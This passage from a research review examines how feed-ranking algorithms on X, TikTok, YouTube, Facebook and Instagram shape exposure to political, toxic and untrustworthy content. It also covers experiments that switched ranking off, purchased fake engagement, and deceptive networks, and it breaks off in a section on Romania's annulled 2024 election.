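What real users like on X today depends partly on what X has shown them over the years, which makes it hard to separate their own preferences from the algorithm's influence. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, avoided this problem by using fictional users. They wrote 14 personas from census data and the Pew Research Center's political categories, and created 80 X accounts for each. The language model GPT-4o ran the accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account was to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, half of the time in each feed. The model read every post in character and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

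In the table, the amplification figures come from the audit, and the For You shares follow from them.

| Type of post | Following feed | For You feed | Amplification | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
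| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

Toxic posts had the largest percentage increase, but they were rare in both feeds, and the increase was about 1.5 posts per hundred. Polarizing posts, which the researchers define as setting social groups against each other in a moral conflict, increased by four or five per hundred. Someone who sees a few posts a day would hardly notice either change, but a heavy user would see many more such posts over a year.

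The averages also combine groups of users with very different results. The ranking amplified toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts but had no significant effect on toxic posts for right-leaning accounts.

Synthetic accounts suit this sort of comparison because researchers set each persona's politics before the account sees any posts, so the feed cannot have shaped those politics. Researchers can also change one detail at a time. Morosini and colleagues changed the apparent age, gender or location of some accounts but kept the persona the same. On average, this made little difference. Within single personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. X may well have responded to these details differently for different personas, but 20 accounts per group is too few to identify which ones.

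These accounts can't represent the public. GPT-4o may poorly imitate how a conservative pensioner uses X, and the researchers nudged it to react to at least one post in five so that the ranking algorithm would have reactions to learn from. Every account was new, and each chose whom to follow from a page of X's suggestions, so X had already influenced the baseline feed.

The accounts also never replied to anyone, so Epstein and colleagues' explanation alone can't account for why the left-leaning ones saw far more toxic content. X may have predicted their reactions from those of similar users, or treated their visits to a post's replies as interest. Avoiding arguments may therefore not be enough to keep toxic content out of a feed.

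### Does X favour the right?

In the synthetic audit, X's ranking amplified right-leaning posts by 22% for left-leaning accounts and by 25% for right-leaning ones. It did not amplify left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts, and it reduced them by 17% for right-leaning accounts. If the system simply gave each side more of what it liked, one would expect left-leaning accounts to see more left-leaning posts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report that in a 2023 experiment the ranking also promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media.

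The lean to the right in Twitter's ranking predates Elon Musk's ownership. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Twitter and academics on about 2 million users, published in 2022, which found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. The experiment found no such benefit for extreme groups.

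Efstratiou and colleagues reexamined the February 2023 feeds to see which accounts gained from the ranking. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many people's feeds each account appeared in. Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked feeds. The New York Times, the Associated Press, CNN, the Washington Post, the BBC and Fox News all had accounts among the ten most widely seen in the chronological feeds. None of them made the top ten in the ranked feeds, where the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec came third. The ranked feeds also contained about half as many different accounts, 11,800 compared with 22,900.

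Right-leaning accounts gained more than others whether the viewer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. But their advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and its verification status. The ranking probably favored right-leaning accounts because they were more provocative and Musk interacted with them more, though an observational study can't establish the cause. Users saw the lean whatever its cause, but the explanation matters when choosing a remedy, because a rule requiring political balance would leave the reward for provocation in place.

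One result in the same data favours the ranked feed. Participants from the same party saw more similar sets of accounts in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. So in this sample, people's own choices of whom to follow separated the parties more than the algorithm did.

### TikTok, YouTube and Instagram

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with sock puppet accounts. An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes how the team trained accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia on videos favouring one party, then recorded the roughly 394,000 videos TikTok recommended. According to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, the published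 results show that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side. The imbalance came mainly from videos attacking Democrats that appeared in Democratic accounts' feeds. Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, said that differences in how people engage with the videos could not explain it.

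This is evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't measure amplification as the X audits do. The study compared Democratic accounts with Republican ones, and TikTok could have amplified partisan videos heavily for both or for neither. The method does not always find a right-leaning skew. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* notes that the same team's 2023 audit of YouTube found a left-leaning one.

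A newer audit of TikTok, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found almost the reverse of amplification for some subjects. The researchers ran 68 accounts from American internet addresses, most of them in September 2025. They trained 32 of them on a single contested subject by having each watch, like and bookmark 25 videos from one side. For the next 15 days, these accounts scrolled for about an hour a day and watched every video that matched their assigned side, as well as any cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison.

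On TikTok, eight accounts trained on US politics saw a total of 5,117 political videos. Another eight, trained on the claim that the earth is flat, four as believers and four as debunkers, saw 735 videos on that subject, but cooking videos dominated their feeds after five days. The totals for vaccines and climate change were 126 and six. The researchers compared hashtags and found that vaccines were about as popular on TikTok as US politics, so popularity alone does not explain the difference.

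TikTok may be holding back subjects that attract misinformation, although outsiders cannot tell whether it does so deliberately. Such a policy would also hide videos that some users want. Half of the climate accounts sought videos supporting action on climate change, but these almost vanished along with the denial because the feed showed hardly anything about climate.

In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues also trained four accounts, covering both sides of US politics. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), the political videos shown to these accounts started at around −0.7 and drifted to −0.8, the opposite of the lean in 2024. The researchers suggest that US events at the time may be responsible. Democrats held the presidency in 2024 and Republicans held it in January 2026, so one explanation that fits both audits is that attacks on whoever is in power do well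 on TikTok. Neither team tested this, and four accounts over nine days are a weak basis for a general claim.

Newer evidence from YouTube gives less support to the early fear that recommendations draw ordinary viewers into extremism. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) reviews this research. A large audit in 2020 showed that a user could reach extremist channels by following recommendations, but browsing records published a year later showed that most people who watched extreme videos had come from external links or gone to them directly. Researchers call it the amplification paradox when audits find that a system promotes extreme content but real users rarely watch it unless it already matches their preferences.

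To separate the effects of users' tastes from those of the algorithm, later studies of YouTube paired a bot that copied a real user's viewing with one that followed recommendations. Pecher and colleagues cite recent work in which YouTube's recommendations led towards mainstream or moderate videos. They also cite an audit of YouTube's short videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's presidential election, in which the recommendations soon shifted to entertainment. These findings are reassuring about extremism, but the shift to entertainment also means that people who wanted to follow an election got less news about it.

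Journalists' reports are often more alarming. Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026), a Swedish podcast episode, describes how reporters at the radio programme P3 Nyheter posed as eight young voters and analysed more than 10,000 posts on TikTok and Instagram. Nazi and violent material appeared on TikTok within minutes, although the profiles had not searched for political content, and profiles of young men saw much more politics than those of young women. The material is clearly easy to encounter, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of that exposure came from the ranking and how much from the number of such posts. The episode's description gives no comparable finding for Instagram.

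### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Epstein and colleagues looked only at posts from accounts people followed, so their result concerns how X sorted posts from sources its users had chosen. Morosini and colleagues compared whole feeds, so their percentages combine the effect of that sorting with the effect of adding strangers' posts. Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that the order of posts would still be a problem if X left strangers out. The paired bots on YouTube use another baseline, what the user would have watched anyway, so recommendations can look moderate when the user's own choices are extreme.

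Another limitation is that the data came from browsers rather than phone apps. The X audits sampled feeds in desktop browsers, because browser extensions and automation tools work there, and Pecher and colleagues used TikTok's website. People who mostly scroll on a phone may behave differently, and none of these studies tested whether they see the same content.

Automated labels can also create a difference where none exists. The 39% figure for toxic posts depends on Detoxify, a program that scores text for abusive language, and on the researchers' decision to count every score above 0.5 as toxic. Random mistakes would mostly make a difference between feeds harder to detect. But if Detoxify tends to mistake heated political language for abuse, X's ranked feed would look more toxic simply because it contained more politics. Milli and colleagues guard against this best, because they asked the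 readers themselves and then had GPT-4 label the same posts, with similar results.

The audits also describe systems that have since changed. The data on X come from 2023 and 2024, before the changes of 2026, so a new audit of the same kind is needed to find out whether those changes reduced ragebait as much as Bier said.

Even a perfect audit would measure what people see, which can change without changing what they believe. In the 2023 audit, readers thought slightly worse of their political opponents immediately after reading a post, but that effect may have faded within hours. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, the dislike of the opposing political side, after about seven weeks, although some participants' political opinions did shift.

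Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can also miss effects that reach users of both. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking gradually changes the information available to all users. If people write angrier posts to suit the ranking, as Facebook's researchers found publishers doing after the 2018 change, those posts also appear in the chronological feed. An audit that measures only the difference between the feeds will then underestimate the ranking's effect.

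## What happens when the ranking algorithm is switched off or resharing is removed?

The simplest countermeasures are to return to a reverse-chronological feed or to remove reshared posts. Neither change requires anyone to judge which posts are good. European Union law already obliges the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and chronological order is an obvious way to comply. The largest tests of both changes are experiments that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran with outside academics during the 2020 US election.

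### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

In July 2023, seventeen academics and Meta's researchers published the first four papers from their collaboration. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics chose the research questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not restrict the findings. Three of the papers describe experiments on consenting users, each lasting about three months.

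One experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023) moved a random group to a chronological feed and left the others on the usual ranked feed. The chronological group spent about a fifth less time per day on the platforms than the ranked group. Compared with the average monthly user in the US, the chronological group spent 37% more time and the ranked group spent 73% more.

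What they saw changed too, especially on Facebook.

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological order | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative, so the 68.8% increase on Facebook means just under two more posts per hundred. Still, it suggests that chronological order is not necessarily the safe option. A likely reason for the increase is that Facebook's ranking, besides predicting reactions, also pushed down sources that the company distrusted, and a chronological feed removes that protection. The drop in uncivil posts better fits the criticism of engagement-based ranking and the audits of X that found more hostility in the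 ranked feed. Facebook users in the chronological group also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

Another experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, which fits the complaint by Facebook's own researchers that reshares contained an unusual amount of misinformation. But it also cut political news by more than half. Andrew Guess, a Princeton political scientist who co-led the study, explained that most political news in Facebook feeds arrives through reshares, and that more of these reshares come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Participants without reshares clicked and reacted less and knew less about the news, although it is uncertain how far this would hold for all users.

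The third experiment tested the idea that feeds trap people among those who agree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) lowered the ranking of all content from friends, groups and pages that shared a participant's politics. They made the demotion as strong as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Among 23,377 users, the share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, or from 143 views a day to 92. Most of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

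People partly offset the change by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller share of the posts from the other side. They also saw slightly fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation.

None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarization or the other main political attitudes in the surveys. Small samples alone don't explain these results. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (about the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile) or more on any of their eight main measures. They point out that politics and news each made up only about 7% of what the typical user saw on Facebook, and that Facebook is one of many places where people get information. Persuasion is also hard during a presidential campaign, when most people have already chosen a side.

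Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) highlighted that the changes did not reduce polarization. It quoted the introduction to the papers, written by Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project as an outsider. However, the experiments tested whether certain changes to the feed would help over three months in 2020. A company could have contributed to polarization even if none of its proposed changes reduced it.

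### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

The chronological experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. For much of the experiment, the study was therefore measuring an emergency version of the ranking, but the paper on chronological feeds did not report the changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers may have wrongly concluded from the study that Facebook's ordinary ranking protected people from misinformation.

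In a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24% from election day, 3 November, and stayed lower until 8 March 2021. The experiment had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This is the same gap as the 68.8% increase, which uses the ranked feed as the baseline. A considerable part of the gap could therefore have come from the emergency changes.

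A rough calculation suggests that the changes don't fully explain why the ranked feed had a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If they cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and did nothing to the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78% of the chronological feed's share. The drop began only on election day, when the experiment was almost half over, so the correction should be smaller. However, a surge in false claims about the election may have hidden part of the drop. The two sets of data also define untrustworthy content differently, one by ratings of news sites and the other by repeated reports against whoever posted it.

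The paper acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system, but Bagchi and colleagues consider that general caveat too weak when the ranking changed during the study. Two members of the project, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, then took part in a wider argument about whether academics should work with platforms on these terms. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. It adds that other researchers cannot properly replicate findings that depend on a company's own classifiers.

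The project's rules were meant to limit industry control. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their plans before they had the data. Wagner found the work rigorous and trustworthy, but he also called it "independence by permission" and no model for future collaborations, a verdict he was asked about in Tech Policy Press' interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* quotes his criticism that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. This is more a reason to ask what the project left unstudied than to doubt its numbers.

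The dispute affects the results on content more than those on attitudes. The ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than usual, so comparing against it could have hidden some benefit or harm from leaving it. But in the same project, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, 2026) cut exposure to such content by about 70% on both platforms for several months and found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it. The average user had seen little of it. The 24% drop therefore seems unlikely to have concealed a large short-term effect on what people believed.

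### Switching X's ranking on as well as off

The Meta experiments took people off a kind of ranking that Facebook had used for years, so they could not show what happens when someone starts using algorithmic ranking. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of both starting and stopping it on X. They could do this without the company's cooperation because X let users choose between the For You and Following feeds.

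The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. About three-quarters were using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it until a second survey, seven weeks later on average. Of the 4,965 people who completed that survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked one. Each group formed its own experiment, in which some people switched feeds and the others did not.

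The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who stayed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | 95% interval | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
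| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |

None of the changes in the last column was statistically significant. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right, while switching it off moved them by only 0.02. The group that switched it off was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect there. The effects of switching it on are less precisely estimated and could be anything from slight to fairly large. They seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

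In the X experiment, affective polarization did not change significantly in either direction, nor did people's attachment to a party. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram had similar results on these measures. Someone can become more worried about immigration, or less keen on Zelensky, without coming to dislike the other party more.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the ranking changes whom people follow. After the experiment, they collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The gap was clearest for the accounts of conservative activists. There was no significant difference for liberal accounts or news outlets.

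These new follows then changed the chronological feed. The researchers compared participants who had started on that feed and let them record it. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for those who had spent seven weeks with the ranking on than for those who had not. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment. So people who leave the For You tab still see posts from the accounts they started following there. People who had used the ranked feed for years and then switched it off kept following the same kinds of accounts, which would explain why their opinions did not change.

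This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People have to deliberately choose X's chronological feed, and those who do may have traits that also change how they react to a ranking. In the experiment, they were slightly older and better educated than other users and used X more for news. The effects of switching the ranking on and off still differed after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. A more direct test would switch the ranking on for a group of new users and later switch it off for half of them.

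If the explanation is right, a button that turns off the ranking is a weak remedy for people who have used the ranking for a long time. The button would probably work better alongside a prompt to review the accounts they follow, or for people who had never used the ranking. Neither the Meta project nor the X experiment tried this.

### What experiments on individuals leave out

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. Dropping the ranking for a whole platform would be different, because people and publishers would respond to each other.

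The chronological feed experiment did not measure how ranking influences what people post, as Milli and colleagues note. It included about 23,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users at the time, or about one in ten thousand, and no publisher would change its posts for so few people. If everyone had a chronological feed, publishers might publish fewer posts meant to provoke angry comments, but they would have a new reason to post more often.

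Effects on friends can also be larger than effects on the people in the experiment. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite an earlier Facebook experiment in which users could tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The direct effect was about 60,000 extra votes, and the effect on users' friends added another 280,000.

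The same could happen when a platform removes reshares. Someone who doesn't see a false story can't pass it on, so their friends benefit too. In the Facebook experiment, almost all of those friends were outside the study, so the comparison left them out. In studies where many participants know each other, the benefit would also reach friends in the comparison group, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

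Switching off an algorithm may not reverse effects that have built up over years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which long-standing users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, stop using it for a week. They would still speak the language about as well as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Scientists call it hysteresis when removing a cause doesn't undo its effect. The results on X look like an example, since turning the ranking on had an effect that turning it off did not reverse.

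Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not capture the effects of earlier use. They also note that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a general tension in the project between precise estimates and broadly applicable knowledge. A very precise estimate for three months in late 2020 may be of little use for understanding another year or another version of the ranking.

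These are good reasons not to treat a null result as proof that ranking is harmless, but they are not evidence of harm. People's reactions to each other can make the effect on a whole society smaller than the sum of the effects on individuals, or even reverse it. Some evidence also goes against the idea that years of exposure had fixed people's attitudes so firmly that no short experiment could change them. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of their change depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarized.

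Other changes to a feed can also shift affective polarization within days or months. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) both report small shifts from re-ranking. So the length of the Meta experiments is probably not the whole reason they found no shift. Chronological order may be a poor way to reduce polarization, since it doesn't select for any particular kind of post to replace the ones it removes. Stray and colleagues expect their changes would have larger effects if a whole platform adopted them, because the changes would also reach users' friends and alter creators' incentives.

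### Does chronological order resist manipulation?

For someone worried about fake engagement, the main reason to switch off a ranking is not polarization but that bought likes cannot raise a post in a purely chronological feed. Operators of fake accounts also gain nothing there by working out which reaction the platform values most. On X in 2023, the median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Some of that gap arises because ranking gives posts the exposure that produces likes, but it still shows how strongly a ranked feed favours posts that look popular.

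Forged reactions would still have some value. In the music experiment described earlier, visible download counts influenced people's choices even when the songs were in random order. A large number of likes or followers may likewise persuade someone to trust a post or follow the account behind it, and in a chronological feed, each new follower adds to the audience for the account's posts.

The bigger weakness is that chronological order gives more of the feed to accounts that post more often, even if nobody reacts to their posts. Suppose a user follows 200 accounts that each post twice a day, and one more that posts every ten minutes. That last account produces 144 of the day's 544 posts, or 26% of the feed. Five such accounts would together produce 64%.

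The closest evidence from real feeds concerns news organisations, which Gauthier and colleagues found supplied 26.7% of posts in X's chronological feed but only 11.3% in the ranked one. Political activists and entertainment accounts had larger shares in the ranked feed. Part of the difference is probably due to how often news outlets post, although the researchers did not test this. A propaganda outlet with enough staff or software could gain exposure in the same way by posting around the clock, and on Facebook, untrustworthy sources had a larger share of the chronological feed than of the ranked one.

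A platform could fix much of this without predicting anyone's reactions. If it showed at most five posts a day from each account, the busiest account in the example would fall from 26% of the feed to about 1%. The operator could run many accounts instead, but would have to persuade people to follow each of them. Users can also unfollow an account that floods their feed, which is easier than working out why a ranking keeps showing them something. The platform could also keep demoting sources that repeatedly post misinformation. The feed would no longer be purely chronological, and somebody would have to decide which sources to demote, but Bagchi and colleagues' findings suggest that such demotions can work.

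If a chronological feed includes reshares, an operator's posts can still reach users who don't follow its accounts. Fake accounts that reshare each other's posts reach only their own followers until a real person reshares one, and then that person's followers see it too. Removing reshares would block this route completely, but it would also stop everyone else from resharing, including the people who shared most of the political news that Facebook users saw. The loss of news knowledge in the 2020 experiment is therefore a serious objection to a total ban.

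A milder option is to slow resharing down. Filippo Menczer, an Indiana University computer scientist who also worked on the critique of the Facebook study, suggests that platforms require CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell humans from software, or charge fees for high-frequency actions such as automated liking and sharing. This would burden someone running 500 bots but hardly affect someone who shares three articles a day. We can't judge from the reshare experiment how well this would work, because it removed all reshares without separating out the automated ones. The benefit would depend on how much of the fake activity comes from software, since people paid to like and share by hand can solve the puzzles.

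## How much fake and coordinated engagement is there, and whom does it reach?

The effect of this kind of friction would depend on how much fake engagement there is, and nobody outside the platforms knows the total. Some researchers buy fake reactions to find out what they cost and how many the platforms catch. Others study networks that a platform has already caught and, if the company shares its records, count the people who saw their posts. The two kinds of results are hard to combine because a post can collect thousands of bought likes without anyone seeing it, while a few fake accounts can reach millions of people.

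### What a few hundred euros buys

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a NATO-accredited research body in Riga, has been buying fake engagement since 2019 to test social media platforms' defences. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round of tests, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers registered four accounts on each of seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and ordered reactions to them from ten sellers.

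The sellers used 30,011 accounts to deliver 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. The total price is unclear, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the price of these orders but also as the price of a separate advertising test, and they put their ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers at about $230. At either price, each like, view, comment or share cost roughly a quarter of a cent on average.

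The researchers followed the reactions for four weeks, and after five weeks they checked which of the accounts still existed.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Bought engagement still online, 2025 | Bought engagement still online, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| X | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | Not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 93% |
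| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | 100% |

(For TikTok in 2025, the report has 83% in its text and 68% in its table.)

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, compared with 13% in 2024 and about 20% in 2021. This average weights all seven platforms equally, and VKontakte, a Russian social network, raises it. Without VKontakte, it is 43%, still a big improvement.

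Platforms that delete fake accounts don't always delete the accounts' reactions. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their reactions in place, and Bluesky removed more than half the accounts but none of the reactions. People reading the posts would still have seen likes from deleted accounts.

Removal may also come too late. The sellers delivered about three-quarters of the orders within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. Most posts get most of their attention in their first days, so a like that disappears in the third week has probably already had its effect.

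When the researchers reported a sample of the accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter within five days, and X removed only 2.5%. TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the results. It removed the fake activity from the posts the researchers showed it but left similar activity on the rest, so it can apparently find more fake activity than it routinely looks for.

The researchers also ran advertisements on five platforms, mostly through ready-made fake advertising accounts they had bought, and got 206,234 views for €130. The views on the ordinary posts came from the sellers' bots, but the platforms themselves distributed the advertisements, so many of those viewers were presumably real people. That may make the advertising views more valuable than bought reactions. At €0.63 per thousand views, advertising through a fake account looks like a cheaper and more dependable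 way to reach people than buying fake likes and hoping they raise a post's ranking.

Most of the other material these bots promoted was commercial, such as cryptocurrency scams, but the share of political material has been growing. On X they reposted criticism of the Democratic Party, and on Bluesky they followed accounts that criticised Donald Trump. On four platforms they promoted content praising China's armed forces. Some of this activity may not have been paid for, since bots may also follow and repost popular accounts to look like ordinary users. The researchers don't claim to have established who was behind it.

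The sellers' income gives a rough idea of the size of the market. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which analyses suspicious payments, traced four of the ten payments to a seller's own address. One address, which probably belongs to a Russian operator, had received about $265,000 in 26 months, an average of about $10,000 a month. At the prices in the experiment, that would pay for around four million reactions a month. The seller probably has other addresses, and its income at this one fell sharply after the 2024 elections.

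### Three networks and 37 million people

Researchers need exposure records to find out who sees the output of fake accounts, and only the platforms have those records. Meta supplied them for the 2020 US election through the same collaboration that ran the experiments on chronological feeds and reshares. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed them in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*.

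A deceptive online network is a coordinated effort that misleads people about who is behind it, though its posts may be true. Meta removed 49 such networks that targeted Americans between June 2020 and February 2021. Thirteen had a political or other strategic goal, and the other 36 used political posts to make money, usually by drawing people to websites with advertisements.

Together the networks reached at least 37.3 million adult Facebook users in the US, about 15% of the total, and 3 million Instagram users, about 2%. On Facebook, the networks seeking money reached 27.7 million people, compared with 15.3 million for the political ones. Researchers and platforms have often dismissed such operations as spam, and Meta does not always disclose when it removes them.

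Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70% of everyone reached on either platform, while eight reached fewer than 1,000 people on Facebook.

| Network | Facebook users reached | Directly | Through reshares by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge (US, political) | 13.4 million | 1.3 million | 13.0 million |
| A group in Kosovo (for profit) | 10.5 million | 3.6 million | 7.7 million |
| A third network (for profit) | 9.7 million | 0.5 million | 9.4 million |

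The last two columns overlap because some people saw posts by both routes.

Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative non-profit Turning Point USA, ran fake profiles of Americans with a wide range of backgrounds and opinions. The group in Kosovo reached more than ten million people with six fake accounts, a comedy page it had taken over, and memes and links to websites that copied Fox News articles. The number of fake accounts on a platform is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they can do. StratCom's sellers used 30,000 accounts to produce 99,000 reactions, while all 49 networks in the Meta data had only about 4,100 Facebook accounts in total.

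Real people passed on posts from all three networks. About 2 million Facebook users, 5.7% of those who saw the networks' content, reshared it, so their friends could see it too. Meta identified these resharers as unaffiliated with the networks, and most of them probably did not know where the posts came from. CAPTCHAs or fees on rapid sharing would therefore not have prevented most of this resharing.

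### How much did each person see?

The reach of 37 million includes anyone who had a post on screen for more than a quarter of a second, which Meta counted as a view. Over nearly eight months, the Facebook users who saw any network content saw fewer than five pieces of it on average, and most saw less than the average because a small group saw far more. One per cent of all Facebook users accounted for 55% of the views there, and one per cent of all Instagram users accounted for 96% of the views on Instagram.

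Appel and colleagues also had detailed records for people who had volunteered for the wider project. Among those who saw any content from the deceptive networks in the 41 days before the election, it made up 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook. At the 99th percentile, it made up 3%. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but these figures would have to be far too low for the networks to have dominated many people's feeds.

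The people these networks reached were older and more conservative than Facebook users overall. They also spent more time on the platform and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. These differences held whether the networks were political or profit-seeking, and whether people saw the posts directly or through a reshare. Efforts to protect the most exposed people would therefore need to focus on a fairly small and recognisable group.

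It is much harder to say whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Appel and colleagues found that survey participants who had seen posts from two of the profit-seeking networks were worse at telling true claims from false ones, and clicked on more partisan news, than participants who had not. Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for how the participants had differed beforehand. This is consistent with the networks mainly reaching people who already held such views, but the researchers warn that the comparison can't establish an effect or rule one out.

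The figure of 37 million is an underestimate. Meta can't count networks it never caught, and it had not kept all the data on those it did catch. The count also leaves out comments, which were a large part of Rally Forge's work. It doesn't include exposure that a network gained for somebody else either, such as the extra views a real politician's post would get if fake accounts liked it and the ranking then showed it to more people.

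The researchers also could not check how Meta decided which accounts belonged to a network and which were only connected to it, and Meta gave only a limited explanation of its method. If Meta classed some paid helpers as outsiders, the estimated share of the reach that came from unwitting users would be too high.

### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, where TikTok has 9 million users, suspicions about a campaign on the platform helped get the result of a national vote annulled. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had about 5% support in the polls, according to the University of Oxford, but won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December. OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections* (2024) notes that the decision was unanimous. The authorities later barred Georgescu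 from running again.

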